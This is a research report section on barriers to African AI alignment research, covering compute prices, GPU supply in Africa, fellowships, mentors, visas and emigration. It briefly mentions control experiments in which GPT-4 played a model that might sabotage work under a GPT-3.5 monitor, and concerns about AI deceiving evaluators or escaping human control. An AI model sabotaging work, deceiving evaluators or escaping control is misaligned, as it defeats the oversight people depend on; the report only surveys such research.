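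| Fellowship | Compute money | Length | H100 hours at $2.82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows | About $60,000 per fellow | Four months | 21,300 |
| Singapore | Up to $30,000 per project | Under three months | Up to 10,600 |
| Cape Town | About $410 per fellow | Three months | 145, plus a donation |

An Anthropic fellow's compute budget is almost three times the total budget for a fellow in Cape Town. It would run seven H100s continuously for four months, which is nearly enough for the eight-GPU server needed to retrain a large model. In Cape Town, $410 would not pay for one of the autoencoders priced above.

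The real gap was smaller, because the American cloud company Lambda donated GPU time to the Cape Town fellows. The Cooperative AI Foundation reported the donation but not the amount. The fellows also worked on subjects such as how AI agents share private information, which usually need less compute than training does, so a budget of 2% may have suited their projects. But a budget that small limits which projects a fellow can propose, and someone who wanted to train autoencoders or retrain a large model would have done better to apply to Anthropic.

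### GPUs in Africa

The best-known evidence on where AI compute is located comes from a survey by University of Oxford researchers. They checked the websites of nine large cloud companies from the United States, China and Europe and counted 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of linked data centres. Of these, 132 regions in 33 countries had AI chips, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. South Africa was the only African country among the 33, with four such regions, three run by American companies and one by a Chinese company. Two of the four had chips suitable for training models.

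The team's earlier paper, *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins), sorted countries into a "Compute North", a "Compute South" and a "Compute Desert". Most of Africa is in the Compute Desert, where public cloud compute is scarce or absent.

The survey is good evidence about the big public clouds, but it doesn't measure how many GPUs a country has. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* explains that the method records only whether a type of chip is available in a region. The survey also leaves out government supercomputers, private clusters and smaller cloud companies, so it would not include South Africa's national computing centre, Morocco's research machines or the GPUs of Cassava Technologies, the continent's best-known AI supplier.

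Chips described as "available" can also be old. Spheron found in July 2026 that customers could not rent an H100 or anything newer in the African regions of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Spheron benefits if Africans rent from it instead, but anyone with an account with those companies can check this claim.

*The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* estimates that Africa has roughly 15,000 GPUs and less than 2% of the world's data centre capacity. Cassava, founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa, is trying to add more. In 2025 the company said it might spend up to $720 million on "AI factories", its name for data centres built around Nvidia chips, in South Africa, Egypt, Nigeria, Kenya and Morocco. It expected to have 3,000 GPUs in South Africa by that June, according to TechCentral.

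Progress has been slower than that. In November 2026, the head of Cassava's data centre business said the Cape Town site had just over 2,000 GPUs (Bannier, 2026, *Cassava maps path to 40,000 GPUs*). Spheron gives 3,000 for the middle of the year, which may be the planned figure. Cassava hopes to have 40,000 across the continent by 2030. In September 2026, it and Vodafone opened a site in Egypt that rents GPUs to government and business (Whitehead, 2026, *Vodafone Egypt and Cassava Launch Egypt's First AI Factory*). Another South African group has announced a cloud with more than 400 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips (Moyo, 2026, *Local AI cloud project puts over 400 Nvidia GPUs to work*).

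The Cape Town site is already full, and Cassava is seeking up to $1 billion, mostly for more chips, according to a Bloomberg report repeated in *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI* (Popa, 2026). This is a sign of strong local demand, but it also means that small research groups have to compete with companies for space. Masiyiwa has claimed that most African universities already have access to Cassava's compute, according to IT-Online, but he didn't explain whether "access" meant free time, a discount or only the option to buy it.

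As of mid-2026, Cassava had not set standard prices or let customers rent chips online without talking to a salesperson, according to Spheron. CloudAfrica, a smaller South African company, does publish prices. Its *H200 Powered AI Infrastructure* page lists one H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, at R75,000 before tax. The page lists this as an hourly price, but that would be about $4,400 an hour, so it is almost certainly monthly. A chip in constant use would then cost about $6 an hour, compared with $4.87 at Spheron.

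That difference is modest, but monthly billing is a bigger problem for researchers, who tend to use GPUs in bursts. If CloudAfrica rents only by the month, a project that needs an H200 for 100 hours would cost $4,400 there and $487 at Spheron.

The University of Cape Town's African Compute Initiative is meant to expand GPU capacity so that researchers can study AI safety and build tools for local use. It is the only African compute scheme in this section with safety research as a stated purpose. The university describes it in one sentence, without giving the number of GPUs or the rules for who may use them, so an outside researcher would have to ask.

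Alignment researchers would not need much of this capacity. Two GPUs, a thousandth of what Cassava has in Cape Town, would provide 17,520 GPU-hours a year, enough for seven projects the size of the ten-autoencoder study. A donor or a university could reserve that much without building a new data centre.

### Renting from abroad

Most of the world's GPUs are outside Africa, so in practice a researcher in Lagos or Nairobi needs to be able to rent one somewhere like London or Virginia. The distance causes a delay that would annoy someone talking to a chatbot by voice but makes no difference to a job that runs overnight. According to Spheron, a signal takes about 114 milliseconds to travel from Lagos to London and back, and about 166 from Johannesburg.

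Bandwidth is a problem only if the data have to pass through the researcher's own connection. Downloading Gemma 4 31B at 10 megabits a second would take about 14 hours. A rented machine can download the model over its data centre's fast connection, so the researcher only has to send code and receive results. The internal states for the autoencoder project would fill about 40 terabytes if the researcher saved them all, so they should also stay in the data centre.

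*Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* reports daily blackouts in much of West and Central Africa and notes South Africa's history of scheduled power cuts. Power cuts can ruin a university's own GPU server. If a researcher in Lagos uses a GPU in London, a blackout disconnects the researcher but the job keeps running. Even so, a researcher who can't get online for half the day will do less of everything, including alignment research.

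Paying for cloud computing can be harder than connecting to it. *Take the Train* (Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues, 2025) points out that cloud companies usually want an international bank card, while many Africans pay with mobile money, which those companies rarely accept. In 2021 only about 4% of people in sub-Saharan Africa had a credit card. Researchers are more likely than most people to have a card, and some debit cards also work, so that figure exaggerates the problem for them. But a student with neither a suitable card nor a supervisor who has one can't rent a GPU for even an hour, though it would cost only $3.

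Prices are also in dollars. The naira moved between about 1,350 and 1,520 to the dollar during 2026, so the same GPU bill could cost a Nigerian 13% more in one month than in another. A grant paid in dollars removes this risk, and a funder that pays the cloud company directly removes the card problem too.

According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, GPUs without a long contract were sold out across the market in early 2026, and the rent on a one-year contract for an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March. Longer contracts typically require a quarter of the money in advance. A well-funded group in Berkeley can sign one and keep its chips, while a group that relies on a series of small grants has to take what is left, wherever it is based.

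### Whether open-weight models solve the problem

An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download, inspect and change. Said and Shock therefore didn't have to ask Google for access to Gemma's internal states, and a researcher in Dakar could repeat their experiments with the same files. By this argument, African researchers can already do the same interpretability work as outsiders elsewhere, and what they lack is training, money or interest.

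The Brookings essay disagrees, arguing that relying on "open-access AI", a broader term that also covers paid access through an API, leaves African safety researchers dependent on foreign developers. Those developers alone decide which parts of a model to share, with whom and for how long. The essay quotes Sienka Dounia, a technical alignment researcher at ILINA, on meeting scepticism when asking for access to models. It also cites OpenAI and the French company Mistral as developers that became less open, and warns that governments may restrict sharing as AI becomes a matter of national security.

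The point about dependence is weakest for models that are already public. Google can stop releasing new versions of Gemma, but it can't take back the copies people have downloaded. OpenAI also became more open in August 2025, a few months after the essay's research, when it released two open-weight models, the larger of which fits on a single H100. The essay's main example of government restriction was a US rule from January 2025 that required licences to export the parameters of the most powerful models, with exceptions for 18 allies but no African countries. The rule did not cover published models, and the US government dropped it in May 2025.

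API access is easier to lose, since a company can close an account or withdraw a model overnight. Axon Partners Group's *The Sovereignty Paradox* describes a US export-control order that made Anthropic switch off its two most capable models for users worldwide. This account comes from one consultancy, on a page advertising its own paper about such risks. If it is accurate, researchers in Britain lost access as well as those in Kenya.

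The essay makes a stronger case about frontier models, the most capable of their time. Developers keep most of them closed, so paying customers see only the text they produce. Reading a model's internal states requires a job at the company or a special agreement. If the most dangerous behaviour appears only in the strongest models, people who can study only open ones will always be working on outdated problems. Findings also don't always carry over between models, as Said and Shock's comparison with Aya Expanse showed.

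University researchers in Paris or Toronto are shut out of frontier models too, so this barrier doesn't by itself explain why Africa has fewer alignment papers than France or Canada. But researchers in rich countries can more easily get past it by joining the companies, most of whose offices are in a few of those countries. Fellowships are one way in, and over 35% of past Anthropic fellows went on to work full time on safety at the company.

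### Which core work compute blocks

Almost no one outside the companies, in Africa or elsewhere, has the compute and access to do interpretability research on unreleased frontier models. Groups without a substantial grant also can't afford to retrain large models, which costs around $16,000 a month for one server. AI Safety South Africa's $117,000 from Open Philanthropy would pay for about seven months of that, with nothing left for salaries. These groups also can't produce and publish autoencoders for every layer of a large model, because that takes engineers who can run a cluster as well as the compute.

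A large part of the core costs much less, between almost nothing and about $10,000. This includes probing and steering open-weight models, training a few autoencoders, testing debate through an API and running many control experiments. In a 2023 paper, Redwood Research used GPT-4 as the model that might sabotage its work and the weaker GPT-3.5 as a trusted monitor, and any paying customer could use both. The price of compute therefore can't explain why the search found no African-led paper on oversight or control.

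Limited access to compute may still have an indirect effect, because these budgets are for experienced researchers. People learn to do research by running many small experiments that fail, and someone whose free Colab session keeps ending gets less practice than someone who always has a GPU. A researcher may also have to pay for a first result before any funder will consider an application. A few hundred dollars of GPU credit would probably help a beginner who has no suitable GPU and no supervisor with a budget more than another thousand chips in a data centre that rents to companies.

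## Training, mentors and visas

Beginners in alignment research need an experienced person to tell them which experiments are worth running. They usually find one at a university or on a research fellowship, and both are harder to reach from most of Africa than from Britain or the United States.

Before publishing a first alignment paper, a strong computer science graduate in Lagos or Nairobi has to find out that the field exists, learn how to do research, win a place with a mentor and get a job that pays for the work. Any of these steps may require travelling abroad, and for a Nigerian, getting the visa can be the hardest part.

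### University

Nobody seems to have counted how many people in Africa hold a doctorate in machine learning or could supervise one. The best-known figure is an estimate of need from Tom Ogada, executive director of the African Centre for Technology Studies (ACTS). He said that Africa must train at least 5,000 doctoral scholars in AI and machine learning within five years, or 1,000 a year, according to Globeistan's *5,000 PhD scholars to meet Africa’s growing AI needs*. If each supervisor saw one student through every two years, this would take 2,000 active supervisors. A copy of the article from ACTS lists a lack of good supervision among the main constraints on PhD numbers. Heavy teaching loads would make this worse, but comparable figures on teaching loads at African universities are hard to find.

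People who have recently published at the main machine-learning conferences are probably the best placed to supervise interpretability or oversight research. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues collected conference data that give a rough idea of how few there are in Africa. They divided each paper equally among its authors' institutions, so a paper from one university in Lagos and one in London counts as half a paper for each country. At ICML and NeurIPS in 2023, lower-middle-income countries produced 29.6 of about 4,660 papers with a known country, or 0.6%. That group includes Nigeria, Kenya, Ghana and Egypt, but also India. Low-income countries, such as Ethiopia, Rwanda and Uganda, produced 1.3 papers. South Africa is in the same income group as China, so its share can't be separated out.

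Research capacity also varies a lot within Africa. Institutions in Northern and Southern Africa produced about 88.5% of the continent's computer vision papers over roughly the decade to 2022, according to *The State of Computer Vision Research in Africa* (2024). West, East and Central Africa, where most Africans live, produced the rest. A graduate in Lagos or Nairobi is therefore much less likely than one in Cape Town or Cairo to have a published AI researcher in their department. Supervisors alone aren't enough, though, since the search for this report found no core alignment research in North Africa either.

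A shortage of programmers is a weaker explanation for the difference between Cape Town and Lagos, because South Africa and Nigeria have fairly close total numbers of software engineers. Israel has 9.5 times as many software engineers per person as South Africa and 40 times as many as Nigeria, according to AI4D (2024), a programme that supports AI for development. South Africa therefore has about four times as many per person as Nigeria, but Nigeria has more than three times as many people.

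African researchers have created some of the missing training. The Deep Learning Indaba, a yearly gathering with lectures and practical sessions, began in 2017. The African Institute for Mathematical Sciences (AIMS), a network of postgraduate centres, began offering a one-year degree, the African Masters in Machine Intelligence, in 2018. Masakhane started in 2019.

The best evidence of an effect comes from language research. In *The Rise of AfricaNLP*, Belay, Hussen and colleagues (2025) identified 1,902 papers on language technology for Africa from 2005 to 2025. Output grew slowly until 2019 and much faster afterwards. They attribute the faster growth partly to grassroots groups like Masakhane and partly to the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which made it easier to work with languages that have little text. Language research grew quickly everywhere in those years,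 so the timing doesn't show how much of the growth Masakhane caused.

For alignment, the most direct evidence concerns AIMS. Both Cape Town interpretability papers list its South African centre as an affiliation of their first author. Two people are a small sample, and there seems to be no public record of how many Indaba participants or AIMS machine-learning graduates go on to do research of any kind.

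Newer programmes range from small and intensive to very large. AIMS South Africa runs a master's degree in AI for science with Google DeepMind and is aiming for 40 students in 2026/27, according to AcademicJobs' *Overview of the Groundbreaking TUT-Intel AI Study*. AIMS and the FATE Foundation, a Nigerian nonprofit, also have $1.1 million from Google.org to spread advanced AI teaching. They plan to train lecturers at ten Nigerian universities and eventually reach more than 30,000 students, according to allAfrica's report on the Lagos launch, *Nigeria* (2026). *Google-Backed AI Research Programme Reaches South African Universities* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that the South African part began in November with lecturers from five universities. If $1.1 million is the whole budget, it comes to about $37 a student, which might pay for good course materials and lecturer training but won't pay for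 thesis supervision.

### Hearing about alignment

Anyone with a decent internet connection can take an introductory course online, which has removed much of the problem of distance at the introductory stage. Courses run by groups in South Africa and East Africa have drawn a useful number of people for a field this small, but far fewer than graduate in computing in Nigeria or Kenya.

Organisers report that people often show interest and then stop taking part. Many members have other jobs, some have unreliable internet access, and some can't get visas for courses abroad. Recent graduates may also assume that problems this large are for senior people. The organisers are often volunteers, so they may not have time to keep in touch with people who stop coming.

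Kairos, which runs training programmes in AI safety, supports university student groups. Its scheme for group organisers grew from 15 people a semester to more than 100. Kairos now wants to start more groups at "top universities" and pay regional organisers to look after several groups each. If "top" means high in the world rankings, few African universities will qualify. In that case, a paid organiser for West Africa would probably help students in Lagos more than the new groups would.

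Kairos has also concluded that short in-person workshops are the best way to get people who already know about AI safety to work on it full time. It runs such workshops, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but it also runs large remote programmes and can compare the two. It expected to hold six workshops of about 30 people each between June and November 2026. A student in Nairobi who has read the same papers as the attendees may still miss the workshop that would have led them to change career.

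### Finding a mentor

SPAR is a part-time research programme in which newcomers work remotely with a mentor. It is one of the easiest to join from Africa because nobody has to travel, but competition is severe. Kairos, which runs it, received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. It expected to accept well over 500 people, or somewhat more than 8% of applicants. If 1.3% of applicants had come from sub-Saharan Africa, matching the region's share of AI publications, there would have been 78, and six or seven would have won places at the average acceptance rate.

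MATS is a twelve-week, full-time fellowship. Applicants first choose broad tracks, such as empirical research or theory. Those who get through apply to particular mentors, and MATS matches applicants with mentors based on how they rank each other, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*. Applicants don't need experience in AI safety. Fellows receive $19,200 plus travel, housing and weekday meals, so someone without savings can afford to go. They meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also see a research manager weekly.

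Other programmes have similarly open formal entry requirements. Anthropic doesn't require a doctorate, earlier machine-learning experience or published papers, and more than 200 people have been fellows there since early 2025. OpenAI (2026) announced its own safety fellowship in April and gives research ability more weight than credentials. But OpenAI requires references, and MATS contacts some applicants' references. A letter probably counts for more when the selectors know who wrote it. A graduate whose lecturers have never published in the field is at a disadvantage, even if nobody intends it.

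People of all nationalities can apply to MATS, which says about half of its fellows are international, but that figure doesn't show how many are African. None of these programmes seems to publish the number of applicants and fellows from each country. Without those numbers, it is hard to tell whether Africans rarely apply, rarely get offers or get offers they can't take up. Each of these problems would need a different remedy.

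Remote participation would avoid the travel problem. OpenAI allowed its fellows to work remotely. MATS decides case by case and leaves the decision largely to the mentor, but it encourages fellows to come in person because it considers daily contact with other fellows a core part of the programme. About 80% of fellows who apply for an extension of six to twelve months after the initial programme get one, and they can do it from anywhere if their mentor supports it. The first twelve weeks are therefore the main obstacle for someone who can't travel.

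### Visas

MATS arranges J-1 exchange visitor visas for foreigners who come to Berkeley. London is the fallback for people who can't get an American visa, according to *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*, a listing for an earlier round. But MATS does not support visa applications for London, so this fallback is harder for Nigerians and Kenyans, who would have to get a British visa themselves, than for people who can enter Britain without one.

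This table shows how often the United States and the 29 European countries of the Schengen area refuse short-visit visa applications. The American figures, for the year to September 2025, come from the State Department's *Adjusted Refusal Rate*. The European figures come from AXA Schengen's *EU Compliant Travel Insurance is Mandatory for Schengen Visa Applicants* (2026) and, for Kenya and South Africa, The Outlier.

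| Country | US refusals | Schengen refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Senegal | 74% | 52% (2025) |
| Kenya | 68% | 29% (2024) |
| Ghana | 64% | 47% (2025) |
| Nigeria | 57% | 48% (2025) |
| Algeria | 51% | 31% (2025) |
| Morocco | 27% | 19% (2025) |
| India | 22% | 16% (2025) |
| South Africa | 12% | 6% (2024) |

Schengen consulates refused an average of 14.6% of visa applications in 2025, and those in Nigeria refused them at more than three times that rate. Eight of the ten places with the highest refusal rates were in Africa. Rejected applicants don't get back the €90 application fee.

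The American rates are by nationality and the European ones by where people applied, so the two columns are not strictly comparable. A Ghanaian living in Lagos counts under Nigeria for Europe and Ghana for the United States. Some comparisons with rich countries are also misleading. Germans had an American refusal rate of 12%, slightly higher than South Africans', but most Germans can visit without a visa, so those who apply for one are an unusual group.

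Britain refused 1,344,595 Nigerian visa applications between 2005 and early 2026 and granted 2,723,558, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), an analysis of Home Office data. That is a refusal rate of 33%, but it covers 21 years and every kind of visa, from family visits to degree courses, so it is weak evidence of a researcher's chances today.

None of these rates is specific to researchers. An applicant with an invitation, a funded trip and a university post to return to should do better than average. A recent graduate with no travel history, little property and no job may do worse, because officials want evidence that the visitor will go home. The best evidence on AI researchers is from Canada, which hosted NeurIPS in 2018 and 2019. More than 100 people couldn't get visas for the 2018 conference, according to a BBC report republished by Citi Newsroom. One was Mwiza Simbeye, a Zambian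 with travel funding from Google and a recommendation from the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio.

Although the organisers of the 2019 conference gave the Canadian authorities a list of invited people in advance, officials at first refused about 30 of those going to a workshop run by Black in AI, a group for researchers of African descent. They later reversed 15 of the refusals, by which time they had approved 86 applications and about 20 were pending. Among decided applications, the first refusal rate was between 26% and 30%, depending on whether the 86 includes the reversals, and the rate after reversals was about 14%. Pressure from a famous conference therefore cut refusals by half, but few applicants to a small fellowship have anyone to apply such pressure.

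US visa rules became much stricter after the period in the table. A presidential proclamation that took effect on 1 January 2026 suspended new visitor, student and exchange visas for Nigerians, with some exceptions. This included the J-1, so under those terms most Nigerians could not join MATS in Berkeley. The proclamation also covered Senegal, Tanzania, Zambia, Zimbabwe and several other African countries, but not Kenya, Ghana or South Africa. The president can change the list at any time, so applicants need to check the current version.

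An earlier proclamation, from September 2025, put a $100,000 charge on new applications for workers abroad to get the H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers. For a job paying $140,000, the charge equals about 71% of the first year's salary. It was initially set to last twelve months, so an employer hiring now would need to check whether the government has extended it.

Time is a problem even for people who will eventually get a visa. MATS sends its offers in early to mid-November for a programme that starts on 19 January, which leaves nine to eleven weeks. OpenAI promised decisions by 25 July for a start on 14 September, about seven weeks later. NeurIPS warns in *Visa Information 2026* that workshop authors who wait for their paper's acceptance before applying for an American visa will very likely get the decision too late. Newcomers with a workshop paper therefore have to pay for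 a conference place and apply for a visa before they know whether they will be presenting.

*How Visa-Free Policies Fuel International Research Collaboration* (2025) cites earlier studies which found that visa restrictions reduce travel between countries and weaken research collaboration. But visa restrictions alone can't explain why some African countries produce alignment research and others don't. South Africa fits that explanation, since it has low refusal rates and all the core alignment papers on this report's list. The American refusal rates for Madagascar and Namibia are also low, at 17% each, yet the search found no alignment research in either country. Kenya has one of the highest refusal rates in the table and an active safety group. Visas probably matter most in countries that already have people good enough to win places abroad, such as Nigeria and Kenya.

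### Moving the conference

Organisers can avoid some of these problems by holding conferences in Africa. ICLR planned to meet in Addis Ababa in 2020, partly because of the Canadian visa refusals, but the pandemic forced it online. It met in Kigali in 2023. Rwanda gives visas on arrival to citizens of most African countries, according to Devex's *Can Africa host its way to inclusion*, and a major HIV conference met there in 2025 for similar reasons.

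African registrations rose from 16 at the previous in-person ICLR to 261 in Kigali, according to a slide reproduced in an attendee's blog post, *ICLR 2023* (2023). *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!* (2025) puts on-site attendance at 2,015, so if all 261 came in person, about one attendee in eight was from Africa.

Cost and limited places were barriers as well as visas. The organisers of ICLR warned beforehand that costs were much higher than for an online conference, that the venue limited numbers and that sponsors were giving less. The blogger lived in Kigali but skipped the first three days, partly because of the price, and attended the other two on a pass from a local machine-learning event. At that event the blogger presented a poster for the first time, won first prize and met a Meta researcher who had worked on some of the same data. Such meetings can lead to a collaboration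 or a reference, but this one was possible only because a conference was held in the blogger's own city.

Holding ICLR 2023 in Kigali changed who attended more than it changed who wrote the papers. In the data that Bakhtiarifard and colleagues collected for that conference, lower-middle-income countries account for 36.9 of about 3,520 papers with a known country, or 1%. Low-income countries, including Rwanda, account for none. The data contain too many papers for all of them to have been accepted, so they probably include rejected submissions, which would mean that few people in these countries even submitted. Any effect on authorship would take a few years to appear, and ICLR moved to Vienna the following year.

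NeurIPS has since added more sites. In 2025 it met in Mexico City as well as San Diego to ease travel problems, according to Briefly's *Scientists skip key US meetings*. Its 2026 sites are Sydney, Atlanta and Paris. Paris gives Nigerians an alternative to the United States, although consulates in Nigeria refuse almost half of Schengen visa applications.

### Jobs and the pull of a few cities

Fellowships are a common way into a job, and Anthropic has a record of hiring its own fellows. Kairos has identified about 80 people who took full-time roles at core safety organisations after going through its programmes. It believes the most promising participants now start doing useful work within five to nine months, down from its earlier estimate of one to three years. At that pace, a graduate who loses a year to a failed visa application falls far behind.

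Kairos's adverts for its own non-research jobs show how pay depends on location. Its senior roles pay $140,000 to $195,000, rising to $270,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area, with extra pay also offered in London, Washington, Boston and New York. The premium partly covers higher rents. Most Kairos staff can work remotely, and $140,000 would be an excellent salary in Nairobi, so pay alone doesn't force anyone to move. The team meets in person three times a year, though, so visas are still a problem.

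The stronger reason to move is that mentors, employers and funders are in the same places. OpenAI's fellows can work in the same Berkeley offices as other safety researchers, and MATS encourages its fellows to spend their extension in Berkeley, London or Washington. Someone in one of those cities can ask a stranger at lunch why an experiment isn't working, and can change employers without moving abroad. A failed first project does less damage to their prospects, because several people nearby have seen how they work and may offer them another.

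Employers elsewhere have trouble finding good people they haven't met. Kairos reports that many training organisations have no good way to share information about promising participants, which it calls a major bottleneck. It is building a database, Talent Commons, that would let employers search for people who have done well on a programme. The pilot is with American organisations. If AI Safety South Africa and ILINA joined later, employers could find a good fellow in Nairobi about as easily as one in Berkeley.

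The case for concentrating people in a few cities is reasonable. Young fields depend on unwritten knowledge, which people learn fastest by working together. If advanced AI is only a few years away, spreading the same money over twenty cities could slow everyone down. But this argument supports bringing African researchers to the hubs as much as it supports leaving the hubs where they are, and it is much weaker if governments won't admit those researchers.

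### Emigration

Many good researchers leave Africa. *The African AI landscape*, an essay by a researcher who has worked in Benin, South Africa and Rwanda, describes AIMS graduates going abroad for doctorates and postdoctoral posts. It also reports that a growing share return or never leave. This is one insider's impression, and there seem to be no figures to check it against.

In computer vision, *Towards a Better Understanding of the Computer Vision Research Community in Africa* (2023) identifies 49 authors who were working outside Africa but had previously worked at an African institution. The true number of emigrants is probably higher, because someone who left straight after a first degree may never have published from an African address. But the 49 could also include a few foreigners who once held a post in Africa.

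Emigration lowers the count of African-led work only if the person would have led such work at home. A graduate in Lagos with no local supervisor might never have written an alignment paper there. If the same person moves to Toronto and writes three, Lagos loses no alignment papers and the field gains a Nigerian researcher. But Lagos may lose a lecturer who could have supervised the next ten students, and that loss grows over time without appearing in any count of papers.

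Researchers abroad can also help people at home by supervising students remotely or vouching for a new group to a grantmaker. Timnit Gebru and Rediet Abebe, both from Ethiopia, founded Black in AI while building careers in the United States. It has since given more than $2 million to over 600 people from more than 40 countries to attend major AI conferences, according to Black in AI's *BAI’s NeurIPS Workshop and Travel Grant Program* (2025). It has also helped more than 900 students prepare for graduate school, which probably leads some of them to emigrate. Such help may not last, however. Black in AI paused its travel grants and its NeurIPS workshop in 2025.

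Joint papers are another benefit, although an affiliation count can miss them. *The Rise of AfricaNLP*, a survey of African research by Belay and colleagues, has fourteen authors, at least six of whom give addresses at African universities or companies. It does not count as African-led because the first author's main address is in Mexico and the last author's is in London.

Some programmes try to give people the benefits of going abroad without losing them permanently. Africa–Europe CoRE AI's *Kujenga Akwaaba Framtid* describes a yearly cycle in which African students take a six-week AI course on their own campus, make a research visit to Europe and come back to teach the next group. A similar scheme for alignment could be small, because five people a year returning from Berkeley or London to university posts would soon outnumber everyone now doing core alignment research in Africa.

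### How the losses compound

The following table is an illustration, not an estimate. It follows 10,000 strong graduates in a country with good universities and easy travel, and another 10,000 in Lagos and Nairobi. The 8% is close to SPAR's acceptance rate, and the other percentages are guesses.

| Step | Comparison country | People left | Lagos and Nairobi | People left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn to do research | 50% | 5,000 | 35% | 3,500 |
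| Hear of alignment and apply | 20% | 1,000 | 14% | 490 |
| Win a fellowship and take it up | 8% | 80 | 4% | 20 |
| Get a research job and publish | 50% | 40 | 35% | 7 |

At three of the steps, graduates in Lagos and Nairobi get through at 70% of the comparison country's rate. At the fellowship step they get through at half the rate, because 6% win places and a third of those can neither get a visa nor take part remotely. No single difference is enormous, but together they multiply to 0.17 (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.7), so about six times as many people in the comparison country publish a paper.

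Fixing one step has a limited effect. If everyone who won a fellowship could take it up, the number would rise from seven to ten. Raising the share who hear of alignment and apply from 14% to 20% would also give ten. Doing both would give about fifteen, still well below 40.

Emigration widens the gap further when African-led work is counted by affiliation. If five of the seven published from jobs in California or London, only two papers would count for Africa, and a gap of six to one in people would become twenty to one in papers.

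The chain also leaves out a shorter route, in which students work with local university supervisors and need neither a fellowship place in Berkeley nor an American visa. The two Cape Town interpretability papers came from students who did this in South Africa. If one in a hundred of the 3,500 research-ready graduates in Lagos and Nairobi found a local supervisor for an alignment project, and half of those published, that would add about 17 papers, all African-led, which is more than twice as many as the fellowship route produces.

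## Whether African researchers choose other safety problems

Shortages of money, compute, mentors and visas can explain why there is so little African alignment research only if African researchers would do core alignment work given the chance. Many African writers on AI safety say other dangers are more urgent. If most researchers on the continent agree, the shortage of alignment papers is partly a choice, and a funder who removed every obstacle would still find few people who wanted to do the work.

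### The African agenda

Segun and 24 colleagues give the fullest account of those other dangers in a 2025 paper. They sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society, the same groups as in that year's *International AI Safety Report*, but most of their examples are African. Altered audio clips and social media bots spread false stories during Kenya's 2022 elections. Companies in rich countries may automate the customer service work they now send to Kenya and Ghana. African firms build health and education tools on models that may be less reliable for African users because they were trained mostly on American and European data.

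Loss of control gets very little space. It shares a heading with militarisation and abuse, but the text under that heading is about armed drones, private military contractors and terrorists who might hijack AI weapons. The danger there comes mainly from people, not from a system working against its developers. Segun and colleagues define alignment in a footnote, and none of their five proposals asks for research on it:

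1. Base AI laws on human rights, with priority for the people most exposed to economic and social harm.
2. Set up an African AI Safety Institute to test local models, study risks in the region and get enough compute to evaluate frontier models.
3. Teach the public, from schoolchildren to policymakers, how AI works and what can go wrong.
4. Build an early warning system for deepfakes and disinformation, with benchmarks in at least 25 African languages.
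5. Hold a yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security, for at least ten years at first.

Co-author Scott Timcke summed up the view at a webinar in September 2025 as "AI safety without justice is just safety for some", according to Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety*.

The paper's best-known finding is that only 26.8% of the African states measured (11 of 41) showed any activity on AI safety. The figure comes from the Global Index on Responsible AI, produced by the first author's employer, the Global Center on AI Governance. The index's researchers looked for government policies, government actions and work by non-state groups on "safety, accuracy and reliability". They counted a country if they found at least one of the three, and they found all three only in Kenya. Their data stop in November 2023, before the African Union adopted its AI strategy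 and South Africa published a draft policy, so the share is probably higher now.

This finding doesn't fit well with the idea that Africans are working on other safety problems instead. The index's category is much broader than alignment and includes work outside government, yet the researchers found nothing in 30 countries. In those countries, the lack of alignment research looks like part of a general lack of work on AI safety.

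More recently, Liz Orembo, who sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy, argued for different priorities in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026). Orembo distinguishes model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceive its evaluators or help someone make a biological weapon. Deployment risks come from how institutions use the system. For example, a credit-scoring system may shut out informal workers, or a welfare system may leave people no way to appeal. Orembo accepts that model risks deserve attention but thinks international bodies measure little else.

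Her main point is that people who write safety rules in rich countries assume that courts, regulators and newspapers work. Publishing a report on a system's faults helps only if somebody can then force the company to fix them. A model could therefore pass every test in London and still do serious harm in a country where nobody can force the company to fix it.

The distinction helps in deciding what to test, but it doesn't divide research neatly. One of Orembo's deployment risks is a medical translation model that fails in a language nobody tested. The patient is harmed in a clinic, but interpretability research might help find the fault inside the model.

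### African writers who worry about loss of control

Other African writers start from the danger that core alignment research addresses. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) took seriously the concern that ever larger models could end up pursuing goals that conflict with human values, and examined what countries in the Global South could do about it through governance. On this view, alignment matters as much to Africa as to anywhere else, because a system that escaped human control would endanger even countries that had no part in building it. Abungu made a similar case with other co-authors in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (2024).

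Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) write in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* that advanced AI could cause huge devastation, or even human extinction, long before its promised benefits arrive. They expect the damage to be disproportionately severe in Africa and note that African leaders seem to have paid more attention to bias than to other risks. They want the Africa AI Council, a new body set up by an alliance of 40 African countries, to appoint a group of experts and then a permanent safety task force.

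The two groups overlap. Abungu, Adan and Wiaterek also co-wrote the paper by Segun and colleagues. Three months before the warning about extinction, Okolo (2025) complained in *A new writing series* that safety debates gave too much attention to "speculative existential risks" and too little to present harms. Jonathan Shock co-wrote both the African agenda and the strongest African-led interpretability paper. A researcher can evidently hold both views, so public statements about priorities are a poor guide to what someone would work on with a grant and a good supervisor.

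People who worry about misalignment don't necessarily do technical research. Abungu is a lawyer, and both the 2023 paper and the Brookings proposal are about governance and expert advice. Greater concern about loss of control among Africans might therefore lead to more policy papers but hardly any on interpretability.

An African researcher who fears loss of control also has a sensible reason to work on something else. If a laboratory in London finds a reliable way to align advanced models and developers adopt it, people in Accra benefit too. But few people in London are likely to write a good safety test in Hausa, so a Hausa-speaking researcher might add more by writing one. The argument has limits, because researchers in Canada and Israel could also leave alignment to others, yet some work on it. It is also weaker because the field is so small that one more good researcher makes a noticeable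 difference.

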